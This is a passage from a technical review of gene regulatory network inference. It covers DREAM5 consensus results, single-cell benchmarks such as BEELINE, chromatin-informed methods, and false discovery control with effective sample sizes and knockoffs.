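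The comparison between the organisms is confounded, however, because yeast had fewer arrays, almost no deliberate changes to transcription factors, and a gold standard that was based on binding and probably less complete. The PORTIA paper also tested three other collections of yeast data against three gold standards. PORTIA had an average AUPR of 0.11 on a collection of natural variation, but only about 0.03 on a knockout collection and a stress collection. Some yeast data are therefore more informative than the DREAM5 table. In cultured human immune cells, however, every method had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52.

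Adding other data helps, but it also changes what the score measures. *Deep and Probabilistic Models for Gene Regulatory Network Inference* (2026) tested five methods in yeast that combine expression data with prior knowledge of likely edges. In a cross-validation on the known edges, their AUPRs ranged from 0.018 to 0.195. In another test, the best method had an AUPR of 0.417 with clean prior knowledge and 0.175 after the researchers added a lot of noise to it, so much of the method's accuracy came from the prior knowledge. These scores are not directly comparable with those from DREAM5 because the gold standard and data differ.

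### The consensus network

Since different families make different mistakes, Marbach and colleagues combined the 29 teams' lists into a consensus network. They averaged the ranks that the methods gave each edge and sorted the edges by this average. Suppose three methods rank one edge 40th, 50th and 60th, and another edge 1st, 2nd and 3,000th. The averages are 50 and 1,001, so the consensus places the first edge, which all three methods rank fairly high, above the second, which one method missed.

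Among the 35 methods, the consensus ranked first on the simulated network, third in *E. coli* and sixth in yeast. No single method did as well across all three, so the consensus had the highest overall score by a wide margin. This makes it useful for a little-studied organism, where the analyst can't know in advance which method will work best. When Marbach and colleagues combined 20 randomly chosen methods, the result was as good as the best or second-best of them in 98% of cases.

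The consensus benefited a good deal from diversity among the methods. Combining three methods from different families worked better than combining three from the same family, presumably because similar methods make the same errors. Poor methods did little harm as long as they made up no more than about 20% of the total.

Hase, Ghosh and colleagues (2013), in *Harnessing Diversity towards the Reconstructing of Large Scale Gene Regulatory Networks*, got a less favourable result for averaging from the same data. They averaged 38 methods: the 29 entries, the organisers' six programs and three more. The consensus scored 30.2 overall, against 40.3 for the best single method. Several of the weaker methods had given high confidence to false edges, which lowered the consensus score. Averaging is thus less robust than the original result suggests, and its accuracy depends on which methods are included.

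When Hase and colleagues combined only the ten methods with the highest AUPR on each network, averaging each edge's ranks scored 56.2, while taking its best rank scored 74.9. In the example above, the best-rank rule would put the edge with ranks 1, 2 and 3,000 first. Even pairs of methods did well if they were very different, with a median score of about 48 to 50.

Choosing the ten best methods requires a gold standard, which a new organism lacks. Hase and colleagues propose choosing them using a similar dataset whose network is known. They measure similarity by whether the same pairs of methods agree or disagree on both datasets. By this measure, *E. coli* and yeast are very similar (a correlation of 0.99), and the simulated data are less similar to either (0.81 to 0.87). Methods chosen for their results in yeast did about as well in *E. coli* as the ten best methods there. This is encouraging,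 but it comes from only two organisms.

A consensus also cannot supply information that all of its member methods lack. *NIMEFI* averaged the ranks from GENIE3 and two kinds of regression, and in *E. coli* the combination was hardly better than the individual methods. The ANOVA-based method, which used extra information about the arrays, still beat it.

For *E. coli*, Marbach and colleagues cut off the consensus list at 1,688 edges, where they estimated a precision of 50%. The resulting network connects 1,505 genes, including 204 transcription factors. They describe half of these edges as known interactions and the rest as false or newly discovered. This can be true only of the edges that the gold standard covers, and the 50% is an extrapolation for the others. If half of all 1,688 edges had been in the gold standard, the network would have recovered 41% of it, and the AUPR would have been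 higher than the 0.119 of the best *E. coli* entry.

### Fifty-three new edges in the laboratory

To check this extrapolation, Marbach and colleagues tested 53 predicted edges that were not in the database. They chose five transcription factors that had not been knocked out in the contest data, each with at least eight new predictions and a known activating chemical. For each factor, they grew normal bacteria and bacteria without its gene, both with and without the chemical, and measured the mRNA of every predicted target.

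A true target should respond to the chemical in normal bacteria, but much less or not at all in the altered ones. If the chemical raises a gene's expression sixfold in normal bacteria and twofold in the altered ones, the ratio of the two increases is 3. The researchers counted a ratio above 2 as strong support and one between 1.8 and 2 as weak support. Twenty edges had strong support, three had weak and 30 had none.

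The 53 tests confirmed 43% of the edges, reasonably close to the predicted 50%. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 31% to 57%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the edges belong to only five transcription factors. The tests also do not prove that the edges are direct. If a transcription factor regulates a second one, which then regulates the target, the response will still disappear in the altered bacteria. Marbach and colleagues say that showing physical binding would require chromatin immunoprecipitation, which Faith and colleagues had used to test CLR.

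The results varied greatly between transcription factors. For *purR*, which controls the production of some building blocks of DNA, ten of 12 predictions were correct. For *rhaR*, which controls the breakdown of the sugar rhamnose, none were. Without *purR*, the share of predictions confirmed falls to 13 of 41, or 32%.

The choice of growth conditions probably explains this. Many treatments affect the production of DNA building blocks, so PurR's activity varied across the arrays and its targets varied with it. RhaR is active only when rhamnose is present, and none of the 487 conditions tested rhamnose breakdown, so RhaR would not have made its targets vary together. The methods had to rely on correlations with other causes, and more arrays under the same conditions would not have helped.

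But this does not explain every result. Four of the seven predictions for *cueR*, a regulator that copper activates, were correct, although no condition specifically tested the response to copper either. Some other treatment may have changed the amount of copper in the cells. A network's average precision is a poor guide to how reliable its predictions are for any particular transcription factor. A biologist using the network would probably learn more by checking whether the data include conditions in which that factor is active.

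### Known regulators that don't track their targets

Marbach and colleagues concluded that mRNA levels of transcription factors and their targets correlate in *E. coli*. Larsen, Röttger and colleagues examined the same 805 arrays in *E. coli gene regulatory networks are inconsistent with gene expression data* (2018) and were much more pessimistic. They took 4,503 known edges from a later version of RegulonDB, about half of them activating and half repressing, and calculated the correlation for each.

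The average correlation was 0.12, compared with 0.02 for all possible pairs of a transcription factor and a target. Repressors had a positive average correlation with their targets, 0.10 against 0.14 for activators, even though a repressor lowers the expression of its targets and would be expected to correlate negatively with them. Other regulators of the same gene could have obscured the effect, but among targets with only one known regulator, the averages were still 0.19 for repressors and 0.20 for activators. In the simulated DREAM5 data, by contrast, the averages were −0.23 for repressors and 0.21 for activators.

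Larsen and colleagues then tested whether the known network explains the data better than a random one. They compared each sample with an untreated one from the same experiment and marked each gene as up, down or unchanged. If an activator goes up and its target does not, the edge is inconsistent with that sample. Under their lenient rule, a target counts as inconsistent only if the edges from all its known regulators are inconsistent. They counted the inconsistencies for the real network, for networks with rewired edges, and for the real network with the expression profiles shuffled among genes. Figures for the random versions are medians of 200 runs.

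| Data | Real network | Rewired edges | Shuffled profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 148,959 | 151,293 (+1.6%) | 148,584 (−0.3%) |
| Simulated | 55,247 | 84,042 (+52%) | 95,710 (+73%) |

The real *E. coli* network fits the data about as well as a random one. The simulated results show that the test can detect a true network when expression follows the simulator's model. Other cut-offs for "up" and "down" gave the same pattern, and edges with strong experimental evidence were only slightly more consistent than the others.

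Larsen and colleagues suggest several explanations. A target may respond to its transcription factor after a delay, so that their levels don't match in a single sample. The cell may control a transcription factor mainly by modifying the finished protein, or a small molecule may switch the protein on or, as with LacI, off. Protein levels also follow mRNA levels only loosely. A curved relationship is a less likely explanation, since rank correlation gave similar results.

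None of these explains very well why repressors should correlate *positively* with their targets. One possible reason, which Larsen and colleagues do not discuss, is that many bacterial repressors also repress their own genes. LexA, for example, represses its own gene and a set of DNA-repair genes. When DNA damage destroys the LexA protein, mRNA levels of *lexA* and the repair genes rise together. An analyst who saw only the mRNA would conclude that LexA activates the repair genes.

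The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that known pairs correlate more than other pairs do. Larsen and colleagues show that this tendency is weak, since a correlation of 0.12 accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in a target. An inference method can still do better than chance with such data, because it only needs to rank some true edges at the top of its list. DREAM5's scoring also did not distinguish activating edges from repressing ones, so a repressor with a strong positive correlation counted as a success. An AUPR of 0.119, nine times the chance level but far from 1, is about what one would expect from such a weak signal.

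However, Larsen and colleagues go too far in concluding that one cannot expect a causal relationship between the expression of transcription factors and that of their targets. Biologists established many of these edges by changing the binding site or by showing that the purified protein binds to it. In the 53-edge test, deleting a transcription factor's gene removed or reduced the response of 23 targets. The causal links are real, but the amount of a transcription factor's mRNA is often a bad measure of the protein's activity. This is a more serious problem for methods that use only expression data than for the idea of a regulatory network.

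### How much an incomplete gold standard can hide

Some of the edges that DREAM5 counted as false are certainly real, and the laboratory test gives a rough idea of how many. If 43% of the consensus network's unlisted edges are real, a measured precision of 50% corresponds to a true precision of about 72%. This is probably near the upper limit, because the researchers did not choose the 53 tested edges at random from those counted as false. The share of unlisted edges that are real must also be much smaller further down the ranking, where the evidence for each edge is weaker.

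Missing edges cannot explain all of the low scores. Suppose the gold standard contains a random tenth of the true edges among the genes it covers. A perfect method would then list all the true edges first, but only one in ten would count as correct, so its AUPR would be about 0.1. By the same reasoning, an AUPR of 0.119 in *E. coli* could belong to a perfect list only if there were about 17,000 true edges among these genes, instead of the 2,066 known ones. The later version of RegulonDB that Larsen and colleagues used has 4,564 edges between transcription factors and genes, including those with weak evidence. For yeast, an AUPR of 0.022 would require about four fifths of all candidate pairs to be real edges, which is absurd. (Known edges are not really a random sample, since biologists study some genes much more than others, but this is unlikely to change the conclusion.)

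A larger gold standard did not raise the scores either. Haury and colleagues also tested four methods on another *E. coli* collection of 907 arrays, with 3,812 known edges. GENIE3 had the best AUPR, 0.081, and ARACNE the worst, 0.050; chance would give about 0.014. The comparison with DREAM5 is rough, because the data differed and some of the additional edges had weaker evidence. But if the methods had mostly been finding true edges that nobody had confirmed yet, one would expect a clear improvement.

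A network in which half the edges are wrong can still save a laboratory a lot of work. If about 1.4% of candidate pairs are true edges, testing 53 random pairs would be expected to yield fewer than one. Marbach and colleagues found 23 among 53 pairs that the network predicted. The network can also suggest what genes of unknown function do. In the consensus network for *S. aureus*, one group of 27 closely connected genes includes several that encode toxins and one that helps the bacterium form protective films. Twenty of the genes had no known function, and their membership in the group suggests that they play a part in infection. This inference depends on many edges, so a few wrong ones need not invalidate it.

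Tracing a mechanism through the network is much less reliable. If each edge has a 50% chance of being right, independently of the others, all three edges in a chain are correct only one time in eight. Predicting how a knockout affects a distant gene also requires knowing whether each edge represents activation or repression, and in these data the sign of the correlation is almost no help.

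## Single-cell data: accuracy and agreement between datasets

The DREAM5 teams inferred a network of 4,297 *E. coli* genes from 805 microarrays. A single-cell experiment can supply tens of thousands of samples, because each cell counts as one. It also avoids averaging over cells, which can create the false associations that Chu and colleagues described, and it lets analysts infer a separate network for each cell type. *Perspective on recent developments and challenges in regulatory and systems genomics* adds that large samples can reveal curved relationships between a transcription factor and its targets, and that cells caught at different stages of development can stand in for a time series. So far, however, accuracy has increased much less than the number of samples.

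### More cells, noisier readings

A cell holds only a few mRNA copies of many genes, and the instrument detects a fraction of them. If it has a 10% chance of detecting each copy, it will miss all five mRNA copies of a gene in a cell 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Biologists call such a false zero a dropout.

Dropouts affect some genes more than others. *AI and computational methods for reconstructing cell-state-specific gene regulatory networks* (Wang and Chen, 2026) points out that a transcription factor with low expression may be missing from the data even when it regulates a target. Uneven dropout can make false edges rank above true ones. For example, a transcription factor might average five copies per cell (standard deviation 4), and each of its two targets 50 copies (standard deviation 40). At 10% capture, the reliability of the measurement is 0.26 for the transcription factor and 0.78 for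 each target. If the true correlations are 0.8 between the transcription factor and each target and 0.64 between the targets, the measured correlations are 0.36 and 0.50. The false edge between the targets then ranks above both true edges, and measuring more cells would not correct the order.

Chen and Mar (2018), in *Evaluating methods of inferring gene regulatory networks highlights their lack of performance*, simulated 1,000 cells from a ten-gene network, then added dropouts by setting each value below the gene's average to zero with probability 0.5. GENIE3's AUROC fell from 0.875 to 0.425, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. ARACNE and CLR scored below 0.5 even without the dropouts, so the ten-gene network was probably a poor test of those two methods.

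Other differences between cells act as confounders. A more deeply sequenced cell has higher readings for every gene, and cells in the same phase of the cell cycle share many active genes. Mixtures of cell types add the false correlations that Wang and Wang described.

Thousands of cells may also cover very few conditions. If they all grew in one dish, the data can't be used to identify the targets of a transcription factor that was inactive there. The same problem affected RhaR in DREAM5.

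### BEELINE

The best-known benchmark for single-cell methods is BEELINE, which Pratapa, Jalihal and colleagues (2020) describe in *Benchmarking algorithms for gene regulatory network inference from single-cell transcriptomic data*. They ran 12 methods on three kinds of data:

- six synthetic networks, each designed to produce a particular course of development, such as a straight line, a cycle or a split into two or three cell types
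- four curated models, which other researchers had published to explain real developmental processes, with 5 to 18 genes each
- five real datasets covering seven human and mouse cell types

GeneNetWeaver, the simulator used in the DREAM contests, did not produce cells that followed recognisable paths of development, so Pratapa and colleagues wrote their own simulator, BoolODE. It keeps GeneNetWeaver's equations but uses a fixed rule for each gene, such as "on if P or Q is on and R is off", instead of choosing at random how the gene's regulators combine. Each simulated cell is a snapshot from a separate noisy run.

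They divided each AUPR by the AUPR of random guessing. For the real data they mainly used early precision, also divided by its chance level. Early precision is the precision among the k top-ranked edges, where k is the number of edges in the reference network.

| Test | Result relative to chance |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, short straight line | AUPR above 2 for 10 of 12 methods |
| Synthetic, split into three cell types | AUPR below 2 for every method |
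| Model of spinal cord development | AUPR above 2.5 for three methods |
| Model of blood cell development | AUPR close to 2 for the same three |
| Model of sex determination | Best AUPR 1.4 |
| Model of brain cortex development | AUPR above 1 for only four methods |
| Real cells, binding data from the same cell type | Early precision mostly close to 1, never above 1.5 |

Some of these ratios are low partly because the reference network is dense, which limits how high a ratio can go. The cortex model has 14 interactions out of 20 possible edges among its five genes, so a perfect method would score only about 1.5. In the densest of the cell-type-specific reference networks, 58% of the candidate edges count as true, which limits the ratio to 1.7. But in the sparsest, only 8% do, so a perfect method would score about 12, and the methods still did little better than guessing. Pratapa and colleagues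 had also tuned the methods' settings to give the best scores on the known networks, which an analyst with a new dataset cannot do.

The three methods that did best on the synthetic networks (SINCERITIES, SCRIBE and SINGE) were close to chance on all four curated models. These methods require a time in development for each cell. On the synthetic networks they used the true simulation times, but on the curated models they used pseudotime, an order that another program had estimated from the expression data. Their scores also fell the most when Pratapa and colleagues shuffled the true times, so errors in pseudotime probably explain part of their poor performance on the curated models.

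The best methods on the curated models and the real data were GENIE3, its faster relative GRNBoost2, and PIDC, none of which uses time. PIDC calculates the part of the mutual information between two genes that no third gene also provides. Like CLR, it then compares the result with the background for each gene.

Many of the false edges on the curated models were cascade errors, as in DREAM3. Results on real data also suggest that the methods pick up indirect links, since most scored higher against STRING, a database that includes indirect functional links, than against general collections of transcription factor targets with a similar density.

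More cells helped only up to a point. Seven methods did significantly worse with 100 cells than with 5,000, and four did with 500. On the real data, ensembles of methods were not systematically better than the best individual method, unlike the consensus in DREAM5. *EnsInfer* describes a different way of combining methods and reports that its ensemble beats every individual method.

Developers still test new programs on BEELINE's small models. *MultiCausGRN*, for instance, reports results on three of them, with 5 to 11 genes each, whereas real applications involve thousands of genes.

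### Larger networks and plain correlation

Chen and Mar had found similarly poor results on real cells. They applied seven methods to two mouse datasets, one with 96 genes from embryonic stem cells and one with 33 genes from blood-forming stem cells. AUROCs ranged from 0.469 to 0.555 on the first and from 0.519 to 0.592 on the second. But their reference network was STRING, and many of its links are not regulatory, so even a method that found only true regulatory edges would have been penalized for omitting the other links.

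McCalla, Fotuhi Siahpirani and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying strengths and weaknesses of methods for computational network inference*, ran a larger test with better references. They used seven datasets from yeast, mice and humans, with 163 to 36,199 cells each, and scored each network against three gold standards. The first contained edges from binding experiments, the second contained edges from experiments that knocked a regulator down or out, and the third contained only edges supported by both kinds of experiment.

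Plain correlation was among the best methods. Across the 21 combinations of dataset and gold standard, it had a median rank of 3 for the accuracy of its top 5,000 edges, level with PIDC and MERLIN, a regression-based method. GENIE3 had a median rank of 4. Most methods were only modestly better than chance by this accuracy measure and by AUPR. McCalla and colleagues suggest that imperfect gold standards may partly explain why correlation did so well. For example, a gold standard based on knockdowns includes indirect targets, so predicting them counts as correct.

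The results were more encouraging for whole groups of targets. McCalla and colleagues called a transcription factor "predictable" if its predicted targets overlapped with its known ones more than expected by chance. The inferred networks had many such factors, while random networks had at most one and usually none. In human stem cells, the predictable factors included POU5F1, SOX2 and NANOG, which keep the cells in that state. In mouse immune cells, they included known regulators of the immune response.

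This helps identify which regulators matter in a tissue, but it does not make the individual edges reliable. Suppose a method predicts 1,000 targets for a transcription factor that regulates 10% of all genes. If 130 predictions are correct instead of the 100 expected by chance, the overlap is statistically significant, but 87% of the predicted edges are wrong.

McCalla and colleagues also tested whether filling in the zeros helps, using MAGIC, a program that replaces each reading with a weighted average over similar cells. For most methods, this made no difference or lowered accuracy. The main exceptions were in the two smallest datasets.

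The number of genes detected in each cell affected the scores more than the number of cells. Cutting one mouse dataset from 36,199 cells to 3,324 left the scores largely unchanged, but cutting a yeast dataset from 17,396 cells to 163 lowered them. GENIE3 and MERLIN did worse on this reduced dataset than on another yeast dataset that had 163 cells to begin with but more detected genes in each.

In three comparisons, single-cell data gave networks about as accurate as those from bulk data on similar cells. This is a practical gain, because one single-cell experiment did about as well as a collection of bulk data from many experiments. But we would expect a much larger gain if a shortage of samples had been the main obstacle.

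### Do two datasets give the same network?

When the true network is unknown, an analyst can at least check whether a second dataset from the same tissue gives the same edges. Kang, Thieffry and Cantini (2021) did this for three human tissues in *Evaluating the Reproducibility of Single-Cell Gene Regulatory Network Inference Algorithms*. They ran each method separately on two independent datasets, kept the 100,000 highest-ranked edges from each, and counted the shared edges. They also checked the edges against a published reference network for each tissue.

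| Tissue | Cells in the two datasets | Edges in common, GENIE3 | Edges in the reference network, GRNBoost2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 20,091 and 20,009 | 45.9% | 4.2% |
| Blood-forming tissue, five cell types | 101,935 and 12,046 in total | 26–56% | 4–7.6% |
| T cells from colorectal tumours | 10,805 and 35 | 3% | 14.6% |

GENIE3 had the highest agreement overall, with GRNBoost2 close behind. If 7% of the genes encode transcription factors, two random lists would share about 4% of their edges for the retina and 1% for the T cells. The retina result is therefore far better than chance. The T-cell result is only slightly better than chance, probably mainly because the second T-cell dataset had only 35 cells. When Kang and colleagues randomly split one retina dataset into pairs of subsets of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 cells, agreement fell as the subsets got smaller.

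The ranking of methods depends on how many edges the analyst keeps. With only the top 1,000 or 100 edges, GRNBoost2 and CLR usually gave more consistent results across datasets than GENIE3 did. GENIE3 and GRNBoost2 also had an advantage in the main comparison because they include only edges that start at a transcription factor, and lists drawn from fewer candidates overlap more.

Higher agreement did not mean higher accuracy. The T-cell networks had the lowest agreement but the largest overlap with their reference network. This does not show that they were the most accurate, because the reference networks for different tissues may differ in density. BEELINE gives a cleaner comparison because its synthetic networks are known exactly. Pratapa and colleagues simulated each one repeatedly with slightly different reaction rates and new cells. The networks that PIDC inferred from two simulations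 of the same network typically shared about 77% of their top edges. SINCERITIES, SCRIBE and SINGE were more accurate on these synthetic networks, but the shared proportion was only 44–52%.

Reproducibility measures random error, but not errors that a method makes every time. In the fan-out with dropouts, the measured correlation was 0.50 for the false edge and 0.36 for each true edge. With 2,000 cells, the sampling error of these correlations is about 0.02. If two laboratories each measured 2,000 cells and kept every edge with a correlation above 0.43, they would report the same network, containing the false edge and neither true edge.

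Real tissues have the same problem whenever both datasets share a confounder. The retina data combined all the retina's cell types, so genes typical of one type would vary together in both laboratories' data. This could account for much of the 45.9% agreement. Mixing cell types cannot fully explain the results for blood, because Kang and colleagues analysed each cell type separately, but the cell cycle and low capture of transcription factor mRNA would still affect both datasets.

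Low agreement is therefore more informative than high agreement. If two networks for the same kind of cell share few edges, most edges in at least one of them are probably unreliable, unless the cells themselves differed.

### Adding chromatin and binding motifs

Expression data alone leave much about the network undetermined, so many newer methods add evidence about the DNA. A transcription factor tends to bind to a short DNA sequence called its motif. It can usually reach that motif only where the DNA is accessible, meaning that it isn't tightly packed into chromatin, the complex of DNA and protein. Some instruments now measure accessibility and mRNA in the same cell.

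Motifs can distinguish direct from indirect edges, and show an edge's direction, where correlation cannot. In the cascade A → B → C, if B's motif occurs near gene C and A's does not, the analyst can remove the shortcut from A to C. If A's motif occurs near gene B but B's does not occur near gene A, the analyst also learns that the edge runs from A to B.

SCENIC, one of the most widely used programs of this kind, works in three steps:

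1. GENIE3 or GRNBoost2 proposes a set of targets for each transcription factor from expression data.
2. A program called RcisTarget checks whether the factor's motif is unusually common near those targets, and SCENIC keeps only the targets that have it.
3. SCENIC scores how active each remaining set of targets is in each cell.

(The GENIE3 results from McCalla and colleagues come from SCENIC's first step alone.)

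SCENIC+ adds accessibility data and a collection of more than 30,000 motifs, and links distant stretches of regulatory DNA to the genes they control. LINGER trains a neural network on large collections of bulk data as well as single-cell data. CellOracle uses the inferred network to simulate what would happen if a transcription factor were missing.

Accessibility matters because short motifs are common. A six-base motif occurs by chance about ten times in the 20,000 bases around a gene, counting both strands, so finding one there means almost nothing. If only 400 of those bases are accessible, the expected number of chance matches falls to 0.2.

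Even so, a motif in accessible DNA does not prove regulation. Related transcription factors often have nearly the same motif. Wang and Chen also note that an accessible stretch of DNA near one gene may control another, and that DNA can become accessible before the gene's expression changes.

Known or likely edges can also help analysts estimate protein activity, which mRNA measures poorly. If an analyst already knows that LacI represses *lacZ* and *lacY*, a joint rise in expression of those two genes suggests that LacI has become inactive, even if *lacI* mRNA has not changed. The analyst can then look for other genes whose expression follows this estimated activity.

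McCalla and colleagues tested both uses of prior evidence on six datasets with three gold standards each, or 18 comparisons. They built the prior networks from motifs, and also used accessibility data for mice and humans. The table shows how often each addition improved the method.

| Method and addition | Better AUPR | Better accuracy in first 5,000 edges |
|---|---|---|
| MERLIN with prior edges | 17 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
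| MERLIN with prior edges and estimated activity | 15 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| GENIE3 with estimated activity | 11 of 18 | 9 of 18 |

For these methods, the additions improved the overall ranking more reliably than the top of the ranking, which is what a laboratory would test. The Inferelator gained more, as adding prior edges and the same kind of activity estimate improved its first 5,000 edges in 15 of 18 comparisons. Nearly all the extended methods also had a higher AUPR than plain correlation.

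### When the answer resembles the input

A gold standard made from binding experiments is correlated with a prior network made from motifs and accessibility, because binding experiments mostly find a transcription factor in accessible DNA, often at its motif. A method that uses motifs will therefore predict binding better and score higher, whether or not the binding changes the target's expression.

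The results for MERLIN are not entirely circular, however. Six of its 18 comparisons used the gold standard based on knocking regulators down or out. Prior edges improved its AUPR in 17 of the 18, so they improved it in at least five of those six.

The problem is more obvious when the prior and the gold standard share some edges, because a method could score well by copying its input. *Structure-primed embedding on the transcription factor manifold enables transparent model architectures*, which introduces a neural network called SupirFactor, deals with this by withholding 20% of the known edges from the prior and scoring only those.

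This test is much fairer, but some information still leaks through. If half of all genes are known targets of one transcription factor, a method that predicts every withheld gene to be its target will be right about half the time without using their expression data. SupirFactor's developers saw signs of this effect on two datasets, where a stronger penalty on the size of the weights raised the AUPR for withheld edges but made the model's predictions of gene expression worse. They concluded that the model was favouring transcription factors with many known targets, and chose a weaker penalty.

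As with the Inferelator, good predictions of expression are weak evidence that the inferred edges are correct. When SupirFactor's developers shuffled its prior network, the model still predicted expression well but no longer recovered the true edges.

GRETA, a newer benchmark for methods that combine expression and chromatin data, showed a similar gap. It covers 20 methods, 12 datasets and 25 tasks, according to *Evaluating multimodal GRNs*, the documentation for its software, gretapy. The networks did well on prediction tasks and recovered some known interactions, but they were poor at identifying cause and effect in perturbation experiments. Replacing one step of a method, or changing the random seed (the arbitrary number that starts a program's random choices), also changed the network considerably. In BEELINE, by contrast, almost every method gave nearly the same output when Pratapa and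 colleagues ran it repeatedly on the same data. The newer methods have more steps, and small differences can grow at each one.

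## Attempts to measure and limit false edges

No method so far reliably recovers a whole network from expression data, but a short list of edges with a known error rate would be enough for a biologist to decide which ones to test. Marbach and colleagues could estimate the precision of their *E. coli* network at 50% only because biologists had already established 2,066 edges. For a little-studied organism, researchers have to estimate the error rate from the expression data alone.

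If a method reports R edges and F of them are false, the false discovery proportion is F/R, or one minus the precision. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average of this proportion over many repetitions of the study. A procedure controls the FDR at 10% if this average is at most 10%.

The most common procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, starts from p-values. The p-value of an edge is the probability that chance alone would produce an association at least as strong. Suppose an analyst tests a million pairs of genes and keeps the 500 with p-values below 0.0001. Chance would put about 100 pairs below that cut-off, so about 20% of the list is probably false. The procedure uses the most lenient cut-off that keeps this estimated percentage within the analyst's limit.

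### Why shuffling and resampling are not enough

A permutation test calculates p-values by comparing each association with those in shuffled data. It shows only that two genes are associated, so the false edge from A to C in the cascade A → B → C easily passes the test. If a transcription factor regulates 20 genes directly and another 80 through intermediates, a perfect test for association returns all 100, and 80% of the edges are false even though all the associations are real.

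Bootstrapping redraws the samples at random many times and counts how often each edge reappears. The false edge from A to C reappears nearly every time because A and C really are correlated.

*VI-VS* introduces a method for single-cell data and includes an experiment on partly simulated data. Tests for plain association did not control the false discovery rate in this experiment, and the developers dropped them from the rest of it.

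### Samples that repeat one another

Ordinary p-values also assume independent samples. Cosgrove, Gardner and Kolaczyk (2010), in *On the Choice and Number of Microarrays for Transcriptional Regulatory Network Inference*, checked this for *E. coli* microarrays covering 376 conditions from 27 research projects. Conditions from the same project often gave similar profiles. So did cells that had nearly stopped growing, whatever else the experimenters had done to them. The researchers summarised this redundancy as an effective number of samples:

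n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1) · c²]

Here n is the number of conditions and c² is the average squared correlation between the profiles of two conditions. For this collection, n_eff was only 14.7. Even modest correlations between conditions, typically about 0.26, are enough to make n_eff this small.

With 376 independent samples, a correlation of 0.10 between two genes is significant at the 5% level. With 14.7, it has to reach 0.52. Cosgrove and colleagues inferred networks from plain correlation at a stated FDR of 20%, using each sample size in turn:

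| Sample size used | Edges at a stated FDR of 20% | Share false according to RegulonDB |
|---|---|---|
| 376 | 244,460 | 98% |
| 14.7 | 243 | 33% |

The uncorrected network was hardly better than a random list of pairs, which would have been about 98.4% false because RegulonDB listed about 1.6% of the pairs that could be checked.

Adding data can lower the effective number, n_eff. A search for the most varied conditions reached an n_eff of 28.9 with 104 conditions, and n_eff fell as the rest were added. Some well-chosen subsets also gave more accurate networks than the full collection. Several of the most repetitive projects mainly altered single genes, which is surprising because knockouts were so informative in DREAM5. The probable reason is that altering one gene leaves most of the profile unchanged, and plain correlation does not use information about which gene the experimenter altered.

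The correction is not a general solution. Using 13 or 16 instead of 14.7 made the stated rates noticeably less accurate. On another *E. coli* collection, with 46 deliberately varied conditions from one laboratory, the corrected rates did not match RegulonDB well. Cosgrove and colleagues attribute this to the data, which they consider less informative for this kind of inference. But the corrected test still detects any correlation, direct or indirect. It removes indirect edges only because they tend to be weaker, and the formula does not ensure that it removes the right number of them.

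The FDR is an average, and when genes are correlated, the proportion of false findings in a single list can be far from it. In *What FDR control doesn't do* (2023), the computational biologist Eric Kernfeld gives an extreme example in which 1,000 tests of non-existent effects all have the same p-value. At an FDR of 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure returns nothing 90% of the time and all 1,000 false findings the other 10%. *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* (2025) warns that real biological datasets can also produce very long lists of false findings, and recommends running the same analysis on synthetic data that contain no real effects.

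### Knockoffs

Knockoffs apply the idea of a negative control to each regulator separately. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a transcription factor's expression profile that has no link of its own to the target. As Kernfeld explains in *A second miracle of modern frequentist statistics* (2022), a shuffled profile is a poor control because it lacks the indirect associations that a real non-regulator would have. A knockoff keeps them. *The Methodology of Knockoffs*, a guide from Stanford University, describes the procedure, which for one target gene works as follows:

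1. The analyst makes a copy of every transcription factor's profile without looking at the target. The copies correlate with one another as the originals do, and each copy correlates with the *other* originals as its own original does.
2. A method such as the Lasso or a random forest predicts the target from all the originals and copies together, and gives each an importance score.
3. For each transcription factor, the analyst subtracts the copy's score from the original's to get a difference W.
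4. The analyst keeps every transcription factor whose W exceeds a threshold t, the smallest value for which (1 + number of W at or below −t) / (number of W above t) is no more than the chosen FDR.

In the cascade, the target is C and the candidate regulators are A and B, which correlate at 0.8. If both copies differ equally from their originals, the lowest possible correlation between an original and its copy is 0.6. With correlation as the importance score, the competition looks like this:

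| Candidate | Original's correlation with C | Shuffled copy | Knockoff copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (direct regulator) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.48 |
| A (indirect) | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |

Both candidates score much higher than a shuffled copy, but only B scores higher than its knockoff. A and its knockoff tie, so random variation decides which scores higher in a real dataset.

A transcription factor with no direct link to the target is as likely to lose to its copy by a given margin as to beat it by that margin. The number of copies that win by at least the threshold t is therefore an estimate of how many false regulators beat their copies by that much. If 50 originals and four copies win by at least t, the estimated FDR is (1 + 4) / 50, or 10%. The argument holds whatever the shape of the relationship between regulator and target.

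Knockoffs have less power to find true edges when transcription factors are closely correlated. If A and B correlated at 0.95, the copy of B would correlate with C at 0.72 or more, and B's margin over its copy would shrink from 0.32 to at most 0.08.

The added 1 in the formula also means that a list at an FDR of 10% must contain at least ten regulators or none. Most genes probably have fewer than ten, so the analyst has to pool the results for many targets, but the guarantee for one target does not necessarily extend to the pool. In a simulation by Kernfeld, joining two lists that each had an FDR of 10% gave an FDR of about 16%, because the extra findings in the longer list are often false.

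Control of the FDR also depends on the quality of the copies. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) proves that the FDR rises in proportion to the error in modelling how each predictor depends on the others. An analyst can check the copies by swapping some of them with their originals, which should leave the joint distribution of the whole table unchanged. Copies that pass this check are hard to build for thousands of genes, and *PLSKO* describes one of the newer programs for building them with biological data.

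### Kernfeld's test on regulatory networks

Yu, Kaufmann and Lederer (2021), in *False Discovery Rates in Biological Networks*, used knockoffs to limit false edges in networks based on partial correlation. In *Transcriptome data are insufficient to control false discoveries in regulatory network inference* (2024), Kernfeld and colleagues tested whether knockoffs give correct error rates for gene regulation itself.

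Kernfeld and colleagues' procedure accounted for indirect effects, nonlinear responses and measured confounders. They also adjusted it to estimate the false discovery rate (FDR) correctly when the gold standard is incomplete. When they checked the inferred edges against chromatin immunoprecipitation and other gold standards, the share of false edges was higher than the FDR the procedure reported. Since the procedure already dealt with the other usual explanations, they concluded that unmeasured confounding is a major cause of false edges.

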